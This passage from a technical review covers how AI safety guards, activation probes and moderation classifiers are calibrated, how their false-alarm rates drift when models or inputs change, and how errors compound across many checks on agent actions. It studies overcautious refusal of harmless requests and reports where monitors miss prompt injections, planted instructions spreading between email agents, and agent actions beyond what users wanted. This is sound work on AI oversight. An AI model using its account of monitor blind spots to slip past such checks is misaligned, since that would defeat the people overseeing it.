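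OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B have almost the same ECE, but OLMo misses six times as much harmful content. Llama's scores look excellent on harmful items only because it flags nearly everything. For example, it flagged a person's account of coming out to their parents and every harmless action in the moral-judgement set.

A large part of Llama's apparent caution came from the format of the question, because Llama tended to choose answer A for reasons unrelated to harm. When Hu swapped the letters on three of the benchmarks, so that B meant "flag" instead of A, Llama's false-positive rate fell from 97% to 33% on the safe prompts with alarming words, and from 100% to 42% on the moral judgements.

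The four dedicated guards in the same study flagged between 4% and 19% of harmless items on six of the benchmarks, while the general models flagged an average of 33%. The guards' average ECE was also lower, at 0.13 on benchmarks they had not trained on, compared with 0.205 for the general models. But ShieldGemma, which had the lowest false-positive rate, missed half of the harmful items. Hu notes that its policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of the misses.

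Lek and colleagues tested newer guards on seven datasets. One of these, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito. The table gives the average ECE over all seven, then the results on PHTest.

| Guard | Average ECE | ECE on PHTest | PHTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.151 | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.075 | 5% |
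| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.238 | 23% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.118 | 0.295 | 27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.119 | 0.134 | 10% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.305 | 20% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.070 | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.235 | 20% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.161 | 0.121 | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.166 | 0.344 | 32% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.654 | 72% |

Average ECE is a poor guide to false refusals here. Llama Guard 4 has a higher average ECE than WildGuard but flags less than a third as many harmless prompts. The largest ShieldGemma flags only 2% of them and still has an ECE of 0.121, so its miscalibration on these prompts must come mainly from too little confidence in correct answers.

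The results also depend on how testers run a guard. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.155 for the smallest Qwen3Guard. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.063 for the same model and benchmark, with a higher F1. A likely reason is that Lek and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's strict mode. If so, that setting also caused some of the model's flags on PHTest.

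Good calibration on ordinary prompts may not carry over to other formats. Pham and colleagues found that a small Qwen3Guard model had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 on eight standard tests but 0.49 on records of an AI agent's actions. Every public guard model they tested had an error above 0.3 on at least one of three unfamiliar formats.

### Temperature scaling

Developers usually correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score, z = ln[p/(1 − p)], by a single number, the temperature T, and converts the result back into a probability. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it, so a T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. Developers choose the T that best fits labelled examples, using a penalty that is heaviest for confident mistakes. This T changes the reported score, whereas the temperature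 in Larsen's experiment added randomness to the model's choice of words.

Hu fitted one temperature for each model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, so every model was overconfident. Scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 across the models. For Llama, it fell from 0.368 to 0.118.

Temperature scaling changed none of the models' decisions. It divides each logit by a positive number T, which doesn't change the logit's sign, so no score crosses 0.5. Llama still flagged 85% of harmless items. Before scaling, its average confidence was about 0.9, but it was right only 54% of the time on a test where guessing would get 50%. With T at 9, a harm score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. The new scores correctly reflect that Llama's verdicts are little better than guesses, which is useful to a developer choosing a moderator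 but doesn't help the people Llama flags.

Random error leads to this kind of overconfidence. In the Gaussian model of the previous section, suppose that half the cases are harmful and that an estimator computes its probabilities as if its scores had no noise. Its log-odds are then too large by a factor of 1 + σ². Dividing them by a temperature of 1 + σ² restores calibration exactly, but the harmful and harmless scores overlap as much as before.

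Temperature scaling does change decisions at other thresholds. With a threshold of t, the scaled system flags a case when

z > T × ln[t / (1 − t)]

At t = 0.5, the right-hand side is zero for any T. At t = 0.1 and T = 2.7, the original score needed for a refusal falls from 0.1 to about 0.003. Recalibrating an overconfident guard can therefore produce many more refusals when the policy is strict. The guard's original scores understated the risk of some requests, and a developer who wants to refuse at a 10% risk should refuse more of them.

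That result still assumes that half of all requests are harmful. If the true figure is 1%, the developer must also subtract ln 99, or about 4.6, from the scaled log-odds. The original score needed for a refusal then rises to 0.998. In this example, the prevalence correction matters far more than the temperature correction, and the two have opposite effects.

Developers should apply temperature scaling before they correct for prevalence. If the log-odds already include a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a temperature of 2 halves the prevalence term too, which has the same effect as assuming a prevalence of about 1 in 100.

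### Methods that move the boundary

Platt scaling fits a slope a and an intercept b, and replaces z with az + b. Developers fit both by logistic regression on labelled examples. The intercept can move scores across 0.5. If a model adds 2 to the log-odds of every item because it prefers answer A, an intercept of −2 removes the error, whereas no temperature can. Platt scaling has exactly the right form in the Gaussian model, where the true log-odds for a score x are

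d'x − d'²/2 + ln[π / (1 − π)]

This is a straight line in x, and the prevalence π affects only its intercept. If the harmful scores are more spread out than the harmless ones, the true relation is curved and Platt scaling can only approximate it.

Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a straight line, and its only rule is that a higher original score never gets a lower probability. Suppose six cases score 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, and only those at 0.6 and 0.95 are harmful. The two harmless cases just above 0.6 break the rule, so the method groups them with the harmful case and gives all three a probability of one third. At a threshold of 0.5, the system now lets through two harmless cases that it used to flag, but it also misses a harmful one. At a threshold of 0.1, it still flags all three. The method needs a lot of data. In this small example, it gives the top case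 a probability of 1 based on a single label.

Contextual calibration needs no labels. Developers give the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and divide the odds of harm it gives every real input by the odds it gave the blank one. This also shifts the intercept. The Aegis guard that rated a space 71% likely to be unsafe gave it odds of 2.4 to 1. If that guard scores a prompt at 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Dividing by 2.4 lowers them to 0.62 to 1, a probability of 0.38, so the guard would now allow the prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

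The same correction makes WildGuard's calibration much worse on average, because WildGuard gave the space only a 0.5% probability of being harmful. Dividing by such small odds turns a harm score of 0.05 into 0.91. When Liu and colleagues applied the method, WildGuard's average ECE on prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. Its ECE fell almost to zero on two datasets of harmful prompts, where flagging everything is correct, but rose from 5% to 25.5% on XSTest, which includes many safe prompts. For the other five guards, average ECE on prompts fell by between 0.2 and 2.9 points. A guard's score on a blank input is evidence about its bias, but a blank input is also safe, so the method corrects for a low harm score as if it were bias even when the score is right.

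Batch calibration replaces the blank input with the guard's average score on a batch of unlabelled requests. An average request then gets a score of about 0.5. That may be reasonable for a balanced test set, but on public traffic, where nearly every request is harmless, it would raise the scores of typical requests to about the usual threshold.

| Method | What it fits | What it needs | Can it change a decision at 0.5? |
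|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One divisor for the log-odds | Labelled examples | No |
| Platt scaling | A slope and an intercept | Labelled examples | Yes, through the intercept |
| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase | Many labelled examples | Yes |
| Contextual calibration | An intercept, from a blank input | No labels | Yes |
| Prevalence correction | Nothing, as the two prevalences set the intercept | Both prevalences | Yes |

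These recalibration methods never reverse the order of two cases, although isotonic regression can create ties. They can move a system to another point on its ROC curve but can't improve the curve. Recalibration therefore doesn't help a developer who sets the threshold to reach a required detection rate, because the threshold changes with the scores and the system flags the same requests. It reduces false refusals only if the scores were too high near the threshold, and the threshold is either fixed or calculated from how bad a missed harm is relative to a false refusal.

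### When the data are different

Hu's large improvements came from fitting on one half of a pool and testing on the other. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and applied it to other datasets, which is closer to what a developer with little data would do. Average ECE on replies fell by at most 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards, and rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, fitted temperatures for prompt-injection detectors on 2,000 examples and tested them on 47,611 others, including disguised attacks and unfamiliar domains. The larger of two Prompt Guard 2 detectors had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.821, which scaling reduced to 0.571. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 93% of attacks and flagged 10% of harmless prompts, both before and after scaling. Scaling raised the average score of the missed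 attacks from 0.01 to 0.29, so a system with a threshold of 0.1 would probably have caught many of them after scaling, but with more false alarms.

Attacks made up 88% of this test set, so the ECE figures would be different if attacks were only as common as they are in real use. But the detector's failure to recognise attacks does not depend on how common they are.

Lan and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model whose developers trained it to give calibrated probabilities. Its ECE was 0.541, hardly better than the rescaled detector's. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, was the best at ranking attacks above harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.897. The researchers rescaled its scores and chose a threshold of about 0.05 on separate examples, mainly to avoid missing attacks. On those examples, the judge missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of harmless prompts. Rescaling could not prevent this,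 because a threshold low enough to catch the lowest-scoring attacks also flagged nearly every harmless prompt.

### Changing the estimator

Reducing both kinds of error requires a better estimator. One way to get one is to train a guard to give every paraphrase of a reply the same score, as Pinneri and Louizos did. Their method also reduced ECE by up to 40%, although they had not trained for calibration. Accuracy rose for five of the six guards, which temperature scaling alone could not achieve because it doesn't change decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Combining their training method with temperature scaling gave the best results.

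They also report that temperature scaling alone made guards more consistent. Among ShieldGemma's ambiguous replies, those scored between 0.25 and 0.75, the share with at least one paraphrase on the other side of the boundary fell from 50% to 3%. But scaling moves no score across 0.5, so it can't have changed any paraphrase's label. It more likely lowered the percentage by moving many stable replies into the ambiguous range.

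Consistency can also spread a mistake. Before training, Llama Guard 3 gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and the paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44. The guard had become more consistent, but it now labelled the paraphrase, an ordinary sentence about security, as unsafe.

Pham and colleagues instead trained a model to judge the same case consistently across formats. They took 1,000 safety cases and presented each as a prompt, a reply, a conversation and a record of one or more agents at work. One part of the training made the model's internal representations of each case more similar across formats. Another penalised confidence higher than the model's average success across formats. On the three unfamiliar formats, the average ECE fell from 0.43 to 0.08 and F1 rose by 45 points.

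Their ablations, which removed one part at a time, separate the two effects. Without the confidence penalty, F1 hardly changed but the average ECE was 0.30, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.18. Without the part that aligns representations, ECE stayed low but F1 dropped by about 20 points. The penalty therefore worked much like recalibration, while the alignment improved the decisions.

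Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, changed what the score predicts. An ordinary guard learns from labels of safe or unsafe. ProbGuard estimates the probability that a reply will turn out unsafe after the assistant has produced only its first few tokens (words or parts of words). To make a training target, the researchers let the assistant finish the same reply 16 times, with chance in the choice of words, and had a second model judge each version. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the target is 0.25:

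target = (number of continuations judged unsafe) / 16

This could reduce false refusals, because the target depends on what the assistant would write. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, all 16 continuations should be harmless, so the target should be zero even though the request contains the word "kill".

ProbGuard's scores matched such targets much more closely than those of 13 other methods. With Qwen3-8B as the assistant, its ECE on one dataset was 0.025, against 0.098 for the best alternative. The comparison favours ProbGuard because most of the alternatives were trained to judge text rather than forecast it. In a test of six types of attack on Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard read ten tokens of each reply and kept every attack's success rate at or below 1%. The training set consisted of 3,000 harmful prompts, and the experiments did not measure how often ProbGuard stops replies to harmless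 ones.

The targets also contain errors. With 16 continuations instead of 128, 3.6% of the safe-or-unsafe decisions came out differently. More samples reduce this random error but not the judge's systematic errors. The judge flagged 5.8% of harmless replies, compared with 39 to 49% for three general-purpose models on the same test. If that 5.8% rate applied to a request with only harmless continuations, its target would average about 0.06. A guard that learned those targets perfectly would have an ECE of zero when measured against them. It would allow such a request at a threshold of 0.1 but refuse it at 0.01, the threshold a developer would set if they considered a miss 99 times as bad as a false refusal.

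## How false alarms rise when the model or its inputs change

Developers choose a threshold using one model's scores on one sample of requests. If the model or the requests later change, harmless requests may score higher, and the same threshold flags more of them. AUROC can stay the same when this happens, because it does not depend on the threshold.

### More false alarms with the same ranking

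In the Gaussian model with a d' of 3, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean flags 1% of harmless requests. An update then raises or lowers every score by the same amount, which the table gives in standard deviations.

| Change in every score | Harmless flagged | Harmful caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| 0 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
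| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |

After the harmless mean rises by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above it. About 9% of harmless requests then exceed the threshold, although the ranking is unchanged.

Upward and downward shifts don't cancel out. If a rise and a fall of one standard deviation are equally likely, the false-positive rate averages 4.6% and the detection rate averages 66%, both worse than before. A rise also multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the target is stricter. After a rise of one standard deviation, a threshold set for 5% false positives would flag 26% of harmless requests, which is five times its target, compared with nine times for the stricter threshold.

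### Updates to the model

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this kind of drift in probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Updating the model changes its activations, which can change the probe's scores even if the probe stays the same.

For each model, they trained a probe on labelled prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version and scored the same prompts with the same probe and threshold. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates, because they tested two of the updates on two datasets each.

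The largest rise in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B v0.1 with the version trained to follow instructions. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that case and changed by no more than that in any of the 18 comparisons. The developer's policy would still be to flag 1% of harmless prompts, so the other 14 percentage points would be unintended refusals.

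The table shows six of the comparisons. The second column gives the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it, averaged over many random splits of the prompts.

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
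| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | × 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | × 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first phase of the study, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value in another, shown in the last row of the table. That probe became far too permissive and caught half as many harmful prompts as before. In the other seven comparisons across both phases, the rate changed by less than a factor of two.

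The first phase mostly compared base models with their instruction-trained versions, and the second mostly covered later updates to models that already followed instructions. Shire and Kim warn against concluding that later updates are safer, because the phases also differed in input format. The first used raw prompts, while the second mostly used each model's chat template. The format can matter a great deal. In a variant of the second phase, no false-positive rate doubled when the probe read only the last position of the formatted prompt, at a newly chosen layer.

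Safety training may be especially likely to cause false alarms. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model for 25 steps on the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset, and the probe's false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer rose to 21 times its target. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times the target. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, although they ran each kind of training only once. If they are right, training an assistant to be safer could make its guard overcautious.

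Checks based on AUROC would have missed almost all of the rise in false alarms. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that fine-tuning often makes probes stale, meaning that their AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or falls below 0.70. None of the probes in the 18 comparisons met either criterion.

Developers who use another company's classifier may not control when it changes. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so customers who set their own thresholds on its scores may need to recalibrate them.

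### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim explain most of the drift with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. The model takes each old score x and moves it to

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The share of these new scores at or above the old threshold is the modelled false-positive rate. In the Gaussian example, if the mean harmless score rises by half a standard deviation and the spread grows by a fifth, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. The change in the mean alone would raise it to only 3.4%.

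Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second phase before they had its scores. They tested the model at seven layers for each of the nine updates, and it matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, since the rate hardly changed in most cases. In the 22 cases where it did change, the model was within that factor in 17, while a version that used only the mean was within it in nine.

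The model can't forecast the effect of an update because it needs scores from the updated model, but a deployer can get those scores by running stored harmless prompts through the new model. Shire and Kim tested a check that estimates the new false-positive rate from the mean and spread of these scores, assuming a bell curve. Across all the layers in the first phase, the check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 2% of them. The check also cleared 90% of the other cases. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold worked about as well as the bell-curve estimate.

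### Resetting the threshold

The deployer can correct the threshold by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold so that 1% of the new scores reach it. This requires no new labels and no change to the probe. In all nine first-phase comparisons, resetting the threshold returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

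Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily return detection to its old level. Before the update, the probe on the Mistral model caught 40% of harmful prompts. After the update, it caught 79% with the old threshold, but only because it flagged so many prompts of every kind. With the reset threshold, it caught 35%.

Repairs designed to improve AUROC may not fix the threshold. Duan's repair maps the new activations back towards the old ones. When Shire and Kim tried this in nine first-phase comparisons, the false-positive rate stayed more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all nine with one fitting method and in six with another.

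Unlabelled traffic is a risky substitute for stored harmless prompts. A deployer could reset the threshold so that it flags the same share of all traffic as before, which works if the harmful share of traffic is stable. But when Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, the extra harmful prompts took up most of the flags and pushed the threshold up. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

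*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) extends the reset to every possible threshold. At each release, the developer uses harmless cases to convert the new model's scores to a fixed scale, where a threshold of 0.3 always gives a 1% false-positive rate and a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.1%. Customers can then keep their thresholds when the model changes.

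Berlin also gives a rule for how many harmless cases this takes. To measure a false-positive rate p to within a fraction r of its value, with about 95% confidence, a developer needs roughly

n = 4 / (r²p)

Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value therefore takes 6,400 harmless cases. With the 1,000 that Shire and Kim used for a reset, a true rate of 1% could appear as about 0.4% to 1.6%. A sample of that size is enough to notice a rise to 15% but not to 1.5%.

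### New kinds of input

False alarms can also rise when the inputs change but the model doesn't. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the language model it monitored. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target. Resetting the first detector's threshold using real prompts lowered its false alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama 2, its average detection rate across twelve kinds of attack fell from 97% to 57%, which shows that much of its earlier detection rate had depended on a threshold that was too low for real users.

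*CyberCane* (2026) compared a new phishing classifier with three conventional ones. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on older collections of email, the conventional classifiers flagged 20 to 23% of the legitimate messages in a 2025 collection, while the new one flagged 5.4%. All four stayed near 1% when the test messages came from the same collection as the messages used to set the thresholds.

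Longer inputs can also raise the false alarm rate. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind's Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on harmless coding requests padded with code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. One probe flagged 1.9% of short harmless prompts and 44% of the long ones. It used the highest scores found anywhere in the text, and a longer text has more chances of containing a high score. A probe that averaged over the whole text flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts but missed 99% of the long attacks. The team selected a design that uses the highest average over short stretches of text. It flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts and 1.2% of long ones, and missed 3% of the long attacks.

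*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail for AI email agents that compares each reply with the emails the agent has retrieved. Heavy copying can be a sign that a malicious instruction is spreading from one agent to the next, or that the user asked for a quotation. Although the calibration data looked perfect, at its default threshold the guardrail flagged 36% of legitimate replies from GPT-6 Luna and 51% from GPT-6.1 Sol.

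Xiao then raised the threshold until the guardrail flagged none of 192 legitimate calibration replies from either model. At that threshold, it still flagged 15 of 192 new legitimate replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%). It also caught only one of 19 Luna replies that passed a planted instruction on to later agents, down from 11 at the default threshold. Sol produced no such replies, so the guardrail's detection rate for Sol is unknown.

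The new requests used different templates and the retrieved emails had different formats, so the experiment can't show which change increased the false alarms. The 192 calibration replies for each model also came from only 24 request templates, which makes them weaker evidence than their number suggests. In an earlier experiment whose calibration and test replies shared templates, the recalibrated guardrail raised no false alarms on the test replies.

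A statistical guarantee on the threshold does not solve this problem, since conformal guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases.

### What to measure after a change

After every update to the model, the guard or the input format, a deployer should measure the false-positive rate at the threshold in use. Stored harmless prompts are enough to measure the effect of a new model, but detecting a change in what users ask also requires a recent sample of harmless traffic, with long inputs and new types of task counted separately. The cases should be as independent as possible. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that confirming a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, and repeated attempts at the same task don't count as separate cases.

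False alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful need to be counted separately. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini in Shire and Kim's study, the false-positive rate in the main test rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also found that when probes fail after a model change, they fail on such prompts. An overall average can easily hide these failures, because such prompts make up a small part of most traffic.

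Resetting a detector's threshold may not prevent false alarms on harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Biswas set the thresholds of prompt-injection detectors to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, and three of the detectors then flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of harmless prompts containing such words. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), by Shire and Kim, many wrongly blocked prompts scored so far above the threshold that no adjustment could recover them, so a guard with this problem needs retraining.

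The deployer should also measure the detection rate on labelled harmful prompts, because a falling false-positive rate is not enough to show an improvement. In the Mistral-7B-Instruct update, the false-positive rate fell, but half the detections were lost.

Privacy rules sometimes prevent staff from reading live requests. For such cases, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) uses a second model to predict whether each of a guard's decisions is correct. On datasets the second model had not seen, its predictions were up to 25 percentage points more accurate than assuming that the guard is always right. But the results varied sharply between datasets, and the second model's probabilities can also lose their calibration when the inputs change.

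## Combining several checks: when errors add up and when they cancel

A guard with a very low false-positive rate can still stop many harmless tasks if it checks each task many times. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, with a check before each one. Developers also put several different checks around the same model. The number of false refusals depends on how the system combines their results and on whether the checks make the same mistakes.

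### When any check can block

Suppose a harmless task passes through n checks, each check wrongly blocks it with probability p, and a single block ends the task. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false block is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 200 checks at 0.1% each, this comes to 18%.

Stricter thresholds can reduce the share of harmless tasks stopped, but they also detect much less harm. To stop only 1% of harmless tasks, each of the 200 checks would need a false-positive rate of about 0.005%. In the Gaussian model with a d' of 3, lowering the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.005% reduces each check's detection rate from 46% to 19%. If only one of the task's 200 actions is harmful, the other 199 checks add false alarms and do almost nothing to catch it.

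*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to agents' own mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. The paper treats this only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and because errors at different steps may be related. Similarly, agents can recover from false blocks, and false blocks at different steps may be related.

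### Correlated errors

Suppose that 99% of harmless tasks never trigger a false block, while the other 1% trigger one at a tenth of their checks. The average rate per check is still 0.1%, but 200 checks now stop only 1% of tasks, instead of the 18% they would stop if errors were independent. But they stop nearly every task in that 1%, so trying again doesn't help the affected users. If each of n checks wrongly blocks a share p of harmless tasks, the total share stopped lies between p, when all the checks block the same tasks, and np, when no two checks block the same task.

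False positives seem to cluster in practice. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a guard for agents' tool calls and includes a manual review of 307 of the guard's false positives, 43.6% of which were harmless uses of sensitive tools. An agent whose job requires such a tool will probably use it repeatedly and trigger the same mistake each time.

Developers can avoid estimating the correlation by setting the threshold on complete tasks. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold that limited the share of safe conversations in which the monitor raised an alarm at any point. This accounts for the number of checks and their correlation, provided later conversations resemble the ones used to set the threshold, including in length. This false-alarm rate stayed within the limit on both sets of harmful and harmless exchanges they tested. Detection depended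 on the quality of the scores. The monitor caught close to 100% of harmful exchanges on one dataset, using a classifier trained to spot harm in unfinished replies, but below 80% on the other, using Llama Guard.

### Agents that make many tool calls

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. Low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip the check. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If these errors were independent, a harmless task with 200 checked calls would have a 55% chance of being blocked at least once.

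Anthropic's remedy is to let the task continue after a denial. The system tells the agent why it blocked the action, and the agent looks for a safer way to reach the same goal. The system stops and asks the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If errors were independent, about one in 80,000 tasks of 200 calls each would have three false blocks in a row. The true rate is probably much higher, because a second attempt at the same goal tends to look like the first.

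Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work, but the figure doesn't separate correct denials from false ones.

Other experiments support giving the agent a reason. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard that enforces a formal policy on tool calls. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 70.9% when its denials included a reason, and 68.9% when they did not. Compared with no guard, only the drop with unexplained denials was statistically significant. Most of these blocks enforced the policy correctly, so the experiment measures how well agents recover from a block rather than how often blocks are wrong.

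False blocks may hinder harmless work even when the task can continue. In *AgentGuard* (2026), a guard on Claude Code wrongly refused in 58 of 300 cases, and the completion rate for harmless work fell from 49% to 42%. The share of runs that met every criterion, including handling harmful steps safely, still rose from 21.7% to 35%.

Misses accumulate over a long task too. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. If errors were independent, an agent that attempted five such actions would get at least one past the classifier 61% of the time. The 17% figure comes from a small sample, and in a later test on 1,053 dangerous commands the classifier missed 11%.

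### Averaging and agreement

A system can also average the scores of several checks and compare the result with one threshold. If each of k checks has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of the average's error is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If the checks' errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is σ²/k, as given earlier. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance never falls below σ²/2, so even an unlimited number of checks is only as good as two independent ones. The guard in the earlier noise example flagged 11% of harmless requests at σ = 1. Averaging checks with this correlation could not reduce that figure below about 4% while keeping detection at 99%.

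If checks give only a yes or a no, a system can take a vote among them instead. The table shows the results when each check flags 1% of harmless requests and catches 90% of harmful ones, and the checks' errors are independent.

| Rule for blocking | Harmless blocked | Harmful caught |
|---|---|---|
| One check flags | 1% | 90% |
| Either of two flags | 2% | 99% |
| Both of two flag | 0.01% | 81% |
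| At least two of three flag | 0.03% | 97% |

Blocking a request only when two checks both flag it nearly eliminates false blocks, but more harmful requests get through because a miss by either check is enough. Blocking when at least two of three checks flag a request produces fewer false blocks and fewer misses than a single check. These gains shrink as the checks' errors become more correlated, and three checks that always agree are no better than one.

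### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap first check screens everything and sends only what it flags to a more expensive second check, which decides. Suppose the first check flags 5% of harmless traffic and the second confirms 1% of those flags. The system then blocks

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or 0.05% of harmless traffic. The second check runs on only about a twentieth of requests, so it can be a much larger model.

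Developers need to measure the second check's 1% false positive rate on the requests that the first check escalates. A check that flags 1% of all harmless traffic may do much worse on those requests, because a request that confuses one model often confuses another. If all of the second check's false positives fall within the 5% of harmless traffic that the first check escalates, it flags 20% of those escalated requests, and the cascade blocks 1% of harmless traffic, the same as the second check alone.

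A cascade, like a rule that requires agreement, misses any harmful request that either check misses. If the first check catches 95% of harmful requests and the second confirms 90% of those, the system catches only 85.5%. Auto mode's classifier is a cascade whose first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking, and whose second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged. The second stage reduced false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised misses on the 52 unwanted actions from 6.6% to 17%.

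A cascade can be more accurate than its best member. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that adding a weak first stage to their strongest classifier sometimes slightly improved on using that classifier alone. They think the two models made different errors, so a first stage with a low threshold removed many of the stronger model's false positives and few of its true positives. They caution that the advantage might disappear against people who look for requests that the first stage clears, since the stronger model never sees those.

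Kramár and colleagues instead let the first stage, a probe, decide the clear cases, both harmful and harmless, and send only requests with middling scores to a language model. This cascade had a lower test error than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers combine several of these methods. They screen conversations for help with weapons, such as chemical and biological weapons. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate training examples.

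*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of a system in which one classifier checked the user's input, another checked the reply as the model wrote it, and either could block the exchange. The paper reports that an early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

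The best-known figure, 0.38%, comes from a third version that covered only chemical weapons. It is the increase in the refusal rate over the same model without classifiers, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 random conversations. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the increase was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the classifiers leave users unaffected, because they can only add to the model's own refusals. The sample was too small to measure an increase that small precisely.

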